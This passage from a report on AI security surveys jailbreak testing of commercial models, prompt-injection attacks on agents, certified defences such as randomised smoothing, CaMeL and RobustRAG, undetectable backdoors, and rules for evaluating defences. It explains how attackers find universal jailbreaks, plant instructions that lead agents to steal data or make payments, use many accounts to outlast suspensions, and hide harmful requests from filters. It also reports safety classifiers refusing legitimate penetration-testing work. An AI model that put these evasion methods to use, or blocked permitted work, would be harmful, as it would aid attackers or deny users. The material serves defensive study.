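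The new system adds about 1% to the computation required and refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports a 40-fold saving in computation, but that is compared with the compute-intensive exchange classifier, not the 2025 system.

The evidence that the successor is also harder to break is good but less conclusive than it looks in the table. The public demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that average rate, a 1,700-hour test would have about a 63% chance of finding none (e^(−1,700/3,700)), so the absence of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The single serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts is more informative, and Anthropic says this is the lowest rate for any method it has tested.

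Some of the attacks that got past the earlier classifiers also made the model less useful. On a set of difficult science questions, the model's score fell from 74% to as low as 32% under certain jailbreaks, so an attacker may defeat the safeguards and still get poor advice. However, the loss varied a lot between jailbreaks, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

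### What outside testers found

Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, ran the same attacks on four companies' models in July 2026 for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They split known jailbreaks into 67 components, mostly from public sources, and combined these into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by experts. The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area, a looser definition than Anthropic's.

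| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

All the attacks drew on known methods, and some providers already defend against them. The weaknesses of Grok and Gemini therefore reflect missing or incomplete safeguards more than a limit of current technology. They also make other providers' safeguards less effective, because someone Claude refuses can try another model.

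The absence of successful attacks is less reassuring than it looks, because when none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be about 0.3%. The attack components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so if the sample was representative, hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks could remain. The test also left out adaptive attacks.

GPT-5.5 shows how much this omission can matter. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for it. But according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's experts developed one in only six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, so FAR.AI and AISI may not have tested the same system. A configuration problem prevented AISI from determining how well the final version held up.

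*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested two Claude models with four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests. Three other models judged every apparent success by majority vote. Both Claude models resisted most attacks, including nearly all of those that disguised the request in a fixed way. Attacks that adapted to the models' answers caused most of the failures, as they did in the 2025 retest of twelve defences.

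### Has breaking the models become harder?

Several comparisons between older and newer models suggest that it has:

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse (AISI) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Cyber jailbreak requests refused (OpenAI) | 59% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 91.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Chance that planted instructions succeed at least once in 15 attempts (Gray Swan, reported by OpenAI) | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 8.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
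| Universal jailbreaks for biological weapons among 500 expert-guided attacks (Timm and colleagues) | 10 (Grok 4.3) | 0 (Grok 4.5) |

AISI compared the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. A publicly known jailbreak bypassed the first system's safeguards, but AISI's experts had to develop a new one for the second. By the end of 2025, they had found a jailbreak for every system they had tested.

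OpenAI's comparison probably exaggerates the progress. According to its system card, the company's fixed set of jailbreaks came from automated attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. If the cyber figures come from the same kind of prompts, the rise from 59% to 91.5% partly reflects how OpenAI chose the prompts. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist one attacker's style, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. Astra also did better than earlier models against separate attackers that adapted over several turns.

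The third test came from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems. It took 1,810 attacks from competitions held in early 2026 and tried them on models that were writing code, using tools or operating a computer. The attacks were meant to make the models do things such as steal data, destroy it or make unauthorised payments. This test provides better evidence than one that uses a provider's own attacks, though these attacks were also chosen beforehand and not adapted during the test.

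Progress has been much slower in some areas. Grok 4.5 no longer had its predecessor's weakness in biology, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks in each of the other four areas. AISI found that safeguards outside biology were often much easier to break. According to Penligent, a security software company, OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-5.6, the successor to GPT-5.5, that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks even in that model. OpenAI had used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 80 years on one chip, to search for such jailbreaks automatically.

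One reason for the difference is that few people have an innocent need for detailed instructions on biological weapons, whereas security staff routinely look for flaws in software and test whether they can exploit them. A filter strict enough to stop attackers will also stop many security staff. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to break into its own systems. The classifiers also block many lower-risk requests as a "safety margin". Fable 5 therefore resists attacks partly by refusing legitimate requests, and the 0.05% refusal rate of Constitutional Classifiers++ doesn't reflect these refusals.

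More capable models aren't automatically safer. In data from a public competition that AISI held with Gray Swan, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into safeguards.

### What repetition does to a low failure rate

A low success rate per attempt can still give an attacker good odds over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

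| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a safeguard makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same odds. That is a real obstacle for a person typing by hand, but a small one for a program that sends thousands of prompts.

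Gray Swan's success rates over 15 attempts, 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, 100 attempts would succeed at least once in about 45% of scenarios against Astra and about 88% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Scenarios differ, and successful attacks tend to be concentrated in the weaker ones, so these figures are upper limits for independent attempts of the same quality. An attacker who learns from each failure could exceed them.

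Attempts on a hosted model also carry a risk for the attacker, which the formula leaves out. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account suspended. The chance of success before suspension is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%,

however patient the attacker is. Without suspensions, success would be almost certain in the end. But an attacker who can open ten accounts raises the 17% to about 84%, so this layer depends on the same account checks that providers use against copying.

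### How far can outsiders trust the results?

Most of the detailed figures come from companies testing their own products. The companies choose the attacks, the definition of success and the results to publish, and each choice can make a safeguard look better or worse. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that protect it in use. The results probably understate the protection of the whole service, but they leave readers without a figure for that protection.

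OpenAI's internal test of planted instructions may instead overstate Astra's resistance. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. However, OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both the training and the test, and defences often do better against attackers they have trained with. Gray Swan's results imply a failure rate of about 0.6%, nearly three times the 0.21% in OpenAI's test, though the comparison is rough because the tests used different attacks and tasks.

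Companies also keep details of their safeguards secret. Sharma, Tong and colleagues say they left some out to protect the system. Without those details, outside researchers can't reproduce the defence or design the attack best suited to it, and a failed attack may show only that they lacked information.

Providers can reply that secrecy and patching are part of the defence, because attackers have to discover how a commercial model's safeguards work by trial and error, and a method that works today may fail next week. Timm and colleagues, for example, rewrote public jailbreaks because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording. But the underlying ideas still worked on two of the four models, so blocking known prompts gives limited protection unless the provider also deals with the ideas behind them.

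Anthropic had to patch Fable 5's safeguards under pressure. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government restricted access to it because Amazon researchers had got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, trained a new classifier and restored access on 1 July. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless programming requests than before.

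The 99% figure describes one known method and doesn't show how well the classifier would work against a variant. Anthropic also reports that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is an outside judgement, but the company itself relayed it.

The episode also showed that people can disagree about what counts as a serious failure. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. At the time of the suspension, it argued that recalling a widely used model over a narrow jailbreak would set a standard that could halt nearly all new releases. It has since drafted a severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Such a scale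 could make companies' reports easier to compare if someone other than the affected company can check the scores.

Patching helps most when an attacker needs the model for a long time. A provider that discovers a jailbreak after a week may still interrupt a project that requires months of advice, but it can't take back an answer that has already told someone how to break into a computer. A successful attacker also has no reason to report the method.

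## Which defences hold whatever the attack, and what do they cost?

A generalisable defence comes with a guarantee that covers a class of attackers, including those who use methods nobody has thought of yet. Its designers state what the attackers can do, such as changing a picture by a limited amount, and prove that no attacker within those limits can do more than a certain amount of harm. Adapting an attack to the defence can't invalidate a correct proof, but an attacker can still exploit a fault in the software or go beyond the limits.

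| Defence | Attackers it covers | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Anyone who alters an input by less than a stated L2 distance | Change the model's label |
| Differential privacy | Anyone who sees the trained model or its answers | Learn much about any single training record |
| CaMeL | Anyone who plants text in material that an AI agent reads | Add actions to the agent's plan |
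| RobustRAG | Anyone who controls a limited number of retrieved documents | Push the quality of an answer below a calculated minimum |

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the alterations it protects against, so it tends to mask them.

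Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection this gives. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the commonest label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The vote then produces the same label for every altered picture whose L2 distance from the original is less than

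R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two terms in the bracket are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud of points around the picture. An attacker who alters the picture moves the whole cloud by the same small step, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. A classifier that labels almost all of the old cloud "cat" must therefore still label much of the new one "cat". In the worst case, the points it labels differently all lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's step. In the example, an alteration of size 0.3 could reduce the share of "cat" labels from 90% to no lower than 75%, and the share can't fall to half until the alteration reaches 0.64.

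The theorem holds for any classifier, including neural networks of any size or design. Its radius is the largest that can be proved from p_A and p_B alone.

### How much a certificate covers

These distances use colour values from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 255 scale, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of up to 163 in one colour value, or about 16 in each of 100 values. But a typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 colour values, and changing each by 1 gives an L2 distance of about 1.5. The certificate doesn't cover that change, although nobody would see it. RobustBench's ImageNet test allows changes of up to 4 in every value, a distance of about 6.1. Adversarial training therefore resists much larger changes of this kind than most certificates cover, but without proof.

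Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet:

| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger certificates but makes pictures harder to recognise. Better denoisers have since eased this trade-off by cleaning up each noisy copy before it is classified. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used an image-generating diffusion model as the denoiser and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the denoising to each picture and reports improvements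 in both certified and ordinary accuracy.

### The price in repeated queries

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likeliest label and 100,000 more to find a safe lower limit for p_A. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture and left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

Small samples can't support large certificates, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label. For n unanimous copies, the lower limit on p_A is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.25 and a price of $1 per 1,000 queries, that gives:

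| Noisy copies per picture | Largest possible radius | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | $0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | $1 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | $10 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | $100 |

A service can avoid most of this computation by voting without calculating a certificate. The vote resists attacks equally well either way. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed only 0.15 seconds per picture and got 65% of the labels right, but the software declined to answer for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can deny users an answer by altering pictures so that the vote is nearly tied, though this doesn't produce a wrong label.

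*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation and reports that certification is nearly ten times faster. The method traces how noise passes through the network, so it appears to need access to the model's internals, which a customer of a hosted service doesn't have.

*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing is unsuitable where security is critical, because even a 0.1% error rate is too high. A service issuing a million certificates could issue up to 1,000 false ones. The paper instead develops a network whose scores can change only slowly as the input changes (a small Lipschitz constant). If the top score leads by a wide enough margin, no small alteration can overturn it, and checking this takes only one pass through the network. In 2019 this approach gave only very loose guarantees for powerful networks, but *LipNeXt*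 extends it to models with a billion parameters. The provider has to build the network this way from the start, whereas smoothing works with an existing one.

### Adding certificates to a commercial service

Smoothing a typical commercial classifier directly works badly, because the classifier has never learned to recognise very noisy pictures. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) put a denoiser in front of the classifier. They trained the denoiser partly to restore the original picture and partly to preserve the label a classifier would give it. When they couldn't see inside the target classifier, they trained the denoiser with substitute models. The table shows results for a standard ImageNet network at radius 0.5.

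| Arrangement | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no denoiser | 4% | 12% |
| Denoiser trained with substitute models | 31% | 56% |
| Denoiser trained with the network itself | 33% | 60% |
| Network trained on noisy pictures | 52% | 70% |

Salman and colleagues then tried the method on the vision services of Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without the providers' help. They used 100 pictures and, to save money, only 100 noisy copies of each. At all four services, the denoiser certified more pictures than smoothing alone. A further test on Azure with 1,000 copies per picture gave better certificates.

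This lets a customer add a proof of robustness to a model whose workings are secret, which few defences allow. But the proof covers only the combination of denoiser, service and vote, so anyone who queries the service directly gets no protection. It also no longer holds if the provider changes the model. If the service uses a stateful defence, it might refuse the customer's queries, because 100 cleaned-up versions of one picture look much like the near-duplicates that such defences block.

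Zhou and colleagues describe a similar defence for text, Erase-and-Check, which protects against strings of characters appended to harmful requests. The software deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a set limit, and runs a filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the attacker's string is no longer than the limit, one of these versions is the request without the string. Covering strings of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks instead of one, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. The guarantee also depends on the filter recognising the plain request as harmful, and it doesn't cover requests that an attacker has reworded.

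### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a single record can influence what a training program produces. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let M be the training program, which includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

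Here ε measures the possible loss of privacy, not the limit on pixel changes. A small ε means the program would produce almost the same results without the record. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions.

This puts a cap on membership inference. Suppose an attacker thinks a record is equally likely to be in the training data or not, and then studies the model. With δ = 0, whatever they observe is at most e^ε times as likely if the record was in the data as if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds can rise from 1:1 to e^ε:1 at most, so the attacker's confidence can't exceed

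e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

For ε = 1, this is about 73%. For comparison, the attack by Shokri and colleagues on models hosted by Google had a median accuracy of 94%. The cap rises quickly with ε:

| ε | Highest possible confidence, from an even start |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

If the attacker starts with a suspicion of only 1%, ε = 1 lets it rise to 2.7% at most.

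Unlike rounding scores or watching for suspicious queries, this protection doesn't weaken as the attacker sends more queries, because the guarantee covers the trained weights and the model computes every answer from them. Retraining on the same records does weaken it. If a provider trains a new model every month with ε = 1, simple addition gives ε = 12 after a year, which raises the cap to almost 100%, though more careful accounting can give a lower total. The guarantee is also weaker for someone who appears in several records, which matters for the small, repetitive datasets that customers use for fine-tuning.

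The usual training method limits how far any one example can move the weights at each step, then adds random noise to the step. This also makes it harder to learn from legitimate but rare examples. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reports 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and no additional data, while similar networks reach about 95% with ordinary training. Accuracy falls less when a model has learned most of what it needs from public data. According to Zhou and colleagues, privately fine-tuned language models come close to ordinary ones on several tasks. Private fine-tuning protects the fine-tuning records but not the model's original training data.

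At ε = 8, the guarantee alone permits near-certain identification. Actual attacks on such a model may be far less accurate than the guarantee permits, but a company that counts on this is again relying on tests of known attacks rather than on the proof.

Other components of a service can void the guarantee even if the training was flawless. Zhou and colleagues cite research on two examples. Many providers remove near-duplicates from their data before training, so adding one person's record can cause the software to delete several others. The training data then changes by more than one record, but the proof assumes a change of only one. Some services also block answers that repeat training text word for word. An attacker can find out whether a particular passage was in the training data by getting the model to produce it and checking whether the service blocks it.

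Customers can apply differential privacy themselves in one situation, when they put private examples into a prompt instead of training on them. In the two methods Zhou and colleagues describe, the software divides the examples into separate groups and gets an answer based on each group, so one person's example can affect only one of the answers. It then combines the answers in a way that satisfies differential privacy.

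### Keeping planted text out of an agent's decisions

Most defences against prompt injection try to make a model recognise or ignore planted instructions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, makes sure that the model reading those instructions has no power to carry them out. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of a meeting and send a summary to a colleague:

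1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. Another model, which can't use any tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
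4. Before each action, the interpreter checks where the data came from and whether the customer's policies allow the action. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't entitled to read it.

An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. Planted text can still affect which of the program's alternatives the interpreter follows, such as whether it adds a calendar entry when the program says to do so if the notes mention a deadline. It can also supply false data for a planned step. If the program reads an account number from an invoice and then pays that account, only a suitable policy can stop the money going to the wrong person.

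### The tasks CaMeL loses

CaMeL's designers reported that agents completed 77% of tasks with the defence and 84% without it on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. In a later comparison in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but agents using it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the rival defence that the paper proposes. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL's code, so the setup may partly explain CaMeL's low completion rate.

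Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five language models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which one agent delegated work to four others. Giving every agent its own CaMeL protection reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average loss was smaller, at 13.4 points, for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which are probably better at anticipating what a program will need.

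Most of the failures occurred because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can fetch another document if it turns out to need one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for that case. In some tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. The planning model also needs an exact description of the data each tool returns, because it has to write code for data it will never see. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results, but a developer needs to write them only once for each tool.

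Whether CaMeL is worth the lost tasks depends on how much a company trusts the model itself to resist attacks. In another test, based on AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that planted instructions succeeded in 1.5% of cases against Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. A company using these models would notice the lost tasks far more than the attacks that CaMeL prevented. CaMeL's benefit is protection against attacks outside the benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed against GPT-5.5.

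### When protected agents work together

CaMeL's guarantee for one agent doesn't automatically extend to a group. An agent treats the text it gets from its tools as untrusted, but it may include that text in a request to another agent, which treats the whole request as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this failure in a system whose three agents all used CaMeL. They also proved that if users can ask for any ordinary combination of tools and agents, a system of this kind with two or more agents and at least one untrusted data source can't guarantee control-flow integrity.

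Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. Instructions go through one and data through the other, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains data from a tool. Averaged over five models, with 949 attacks on each, the results were:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL for each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

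The attacks in this test already existed, so the zero is weaker evidence than the proof. The proof, however, applies only if the software does what the design requires, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the software doesn't always do so. For example, when untrusted data determines whether the program changes a value, the interpreter can miss this indirect influence and may label the value as trusted. The proof also covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each takes instructions from one other agent.

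### Outvoting corrupted documents

CaMeL doesn't stop a false document from producing a false answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which addresses this problem for systems that look up documents before answering (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the retrieved passages together, so a single malicious passage can control the answer. RobustRAG divides the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers.

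Free-text answers are hard to combine because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the answers, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear often enough. The model then writes a final answer based only on those keywords. Suppose ten passages produce one answer each, seven answers mention Everest, and the system keeps keywords that appear at least three times. An attacker who replaces one passage can reduce Everest's count only to six and give a false name a count of only one. Another version combines the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. A probability can't exceed 1, so one corrupted passage has limited influence there too.

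The attacker may write anything in the corrupted passages and may know everything about the system, including the user's question. The proof requires only a limit on how many passages they control. In most tests, that limit was one passage in ten. On a set of questions about recent news, the results were as follows:

| System | Correct answers without an attack | Answers certain to stay correct under attack |
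|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69% | 0% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 38% |

RobustRAG lost no accuracy here, but it could guarantee only about half of its correct answers. It did better in Xiang and colleagues' tests with actual attacks, where it cut the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%. It must run the model once for each group of passages and again for the final answer. It may also struggle with questions that require combining facts from different groups.

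The limit on corrupted passages is the weakest assumption. It is plausible when one malicious page reaches the top ten results of a web search. But Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that plants five passages for each question it targets. If the system retrieves ten passages and all five are among them, the honest passages no longer outnumber the planted ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that a person with no other source of information couldn't answer reliably in that situation either.

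### Limits in principle

Some goals may be impossible for any defence of a given type. Three mathematical results help show these limits, but all three depend on assumptions that real services may not meet.

**Detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them.** Tramèr (2022) proved this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* by showing how to turn a system that can reject pictures into a classifier that never does. Suppose the system accepts and correctly labels all unaltered pictures, and either rejects or correctly labels any picture altered by up to a distance d. The classifier built from it resists changes of up to d/2. Given an altered picture, the classifier searches everything within d/2 of it for a picture that the system accepts, and returns that picture's label. The search always succeeds because the original picture is within range.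 Any picture it finds is within d of the original, so the label must be correct.

Nobody could run this search in practice because there are far too many pictures to check. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out good detectors, and a detector might still be much faster than the classifier it implies. The theorem is mainly useful for judging whether a detector's claimed performance is plausible. Tramèr examined 13 published detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. Such a claim could be true, but so many detectors have been broken that a faulty test is more likely.

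**A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from any practical test.** The proof in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A trainer can build a model that behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. Testers who only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input that reveals the backdoor, and secure signature schemes make that infeasible. For some simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that remain hidden from someone who can inspect all the weights and the training data. That result relies on further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

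Customers who outsource training cannot prove by testing that the finished model has no backdoor. They can instead train the model themselves or demand proof that the provider followed an agreed procedure. They can also neutralise some backdoors without finding them, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any classifier, including one with a backdoor. If customers run the model on their own machine and apply smoothing to it, no trigger smaller than the certified radius can change the label. Smoothing would usually not help against a conspicuous sticker, which is too large.

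**Some filters can't be both fast and complete.** Providers want a filter to use much less computation than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that such a filter can't always distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. If the model can do that much work but the filter can't, a harmful request inside a puzzle looks the same to the filter as a harmless one, so it must let both through or block both. They also describe a setting in which filtering the model's answers is infeasible.

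The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and shows that such models can exist, but some commercial models may not solve these puzzles on request. A provider can make the filter harder to evade by giving it more computing power or by refusing all text it can't interpret, though refusing that text would block some legitimate uses of code and encrypted data. The proof concerns filters that process only the text going in or out, so a provider can also use one that reads the model's activations, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

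CaMeL can make a planted instruction harmless without recognising it. But it works only when the system can trust the user and distrust everything else. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so CaMeL has no trusted request from which to build its plan.

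## How should a defence be tested before it is trusted?

Before anyone relies on a defence, people who know exactly how it works should try hard to break it. Researchers have agreed on most of the rules for such tests since 2019. Many designers still don't follow these rules, and language models have made several of them harder to apply.

### What a good test requires

Carlini and colleagues set out the basic rules in their 2019 guidance for image classifiers. Designers should begin with a threat model, because otherwise nobody can properly test their claim. If they say only that a filter "stops attacks", they can dismiss every successful attack as unfair, and a critic can refute them with an attack that no filter could stop, such as rewriting the model's weights.

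Testers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Otherwise, they may measure only how well the designers have kept the defence secret. In their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner included an attacker who didn't know about the detector, to show that some detectors failed even then. They later regretted not making this purpose clear, and asked others not to cite the study to justify such weak tests.

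The attack also has to be tailored to the defence. Researchers tuned existing attacks to earlier defences, so these attacks can fail against a new one for reasons largely unrelated to its strength. A defence's designers are often best placed to find its weak points, and Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend some time attacking it by hand.

A report that an attack failed means little unless readers know how much effort went into the attack. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask for both the number of queries and the amount of computation. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives all the attacks in a category the same number of queries, so that none looks stronger just because it had more tries. But reusing a ready-made prompt takes far less work per query than using a program to optimise one. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured total computation instead, and found that larger models strongly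 deterred gradient-based attacks that need a lot of computation but gave little protection against templates that need little. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also counts the tokens used by any model that helps the attacker.

Testers must also measure how much a defence harms ordinary use, since a service could block every attack by refusing every request. In simulated agent tasks reported in *AutoDojo* (2026), an assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 36.7% of the tasks without a defence, 5.0% with the PIGuard filter and 1.7% with Protect AI's filter. Both filters kept attack success rates low, but the assistant completed too few tasks for most customers to pay for it.

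Finally, designers should release the defence so that others can attack it. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as they did testing them. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues selected 211 papers on image defences with public code, but could get the code to work for only 46. Most failures came from outdated software and missing instructions. For language models, Nasr and colleagues also recommend an interface that lets people try attacks by hand.

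*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) turns most of these rules into a protocol for testing defences that control an agent's actions. The attacker knows the policy, and testers record successful attacks, completed tasks, delay and how often the agent asks its user for approval. The protocol also sets out in advance what success or failure would mean, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

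### Checking the attack

An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the tester made a mistake. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks to tell these cases apart:

| What should happen | What it may mean if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| The attack works on a similar model without the defence | The attack software is faulty |
| Larger permitted changes make the attack more successful | The search for altered inputs is getting stuck |
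| Very large changes reduce accuracy to the level of guessing | The attack is missing mistakes that must exist |
| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference | The tester stopped the attack too early |
| A white-box attack does better than a black-box one | The defence is hiding gradients |

Running several nearly identical attacks adds little. Carlini and colleagues also warn against following their checklist blindly. A useless defence could pass every item, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences known at the time, doesn't pass them all. Each item is there because it would have exposed a mistake in an earlier evaluation, so the list doesn't cover new kinds of mistake.

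Testers also need to know which existing attacks are strongest, and published comparisons can mislead them. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers. The designers of one attack, ODS-RGF, gave it four substitute models and compared it with the older Square Attack, which had none. Suya and colleagues let the older attack use the same models:

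| Attack | Substitute models | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack, extended | Four | 100% | 117 |

A designer who relied on the original comparison would have overestimated the number of queries an attacker needs by a factor of ten.

Some kinds of access have received little attention. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for services that return just the top few scores, although many commercial services do this. They built a better one, but it mostly did worse than an attack that used only labels. Extra information can't make a competent attacker worse off, so current attacks probably make such services look safer than they are.

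### How often designers follow the rules

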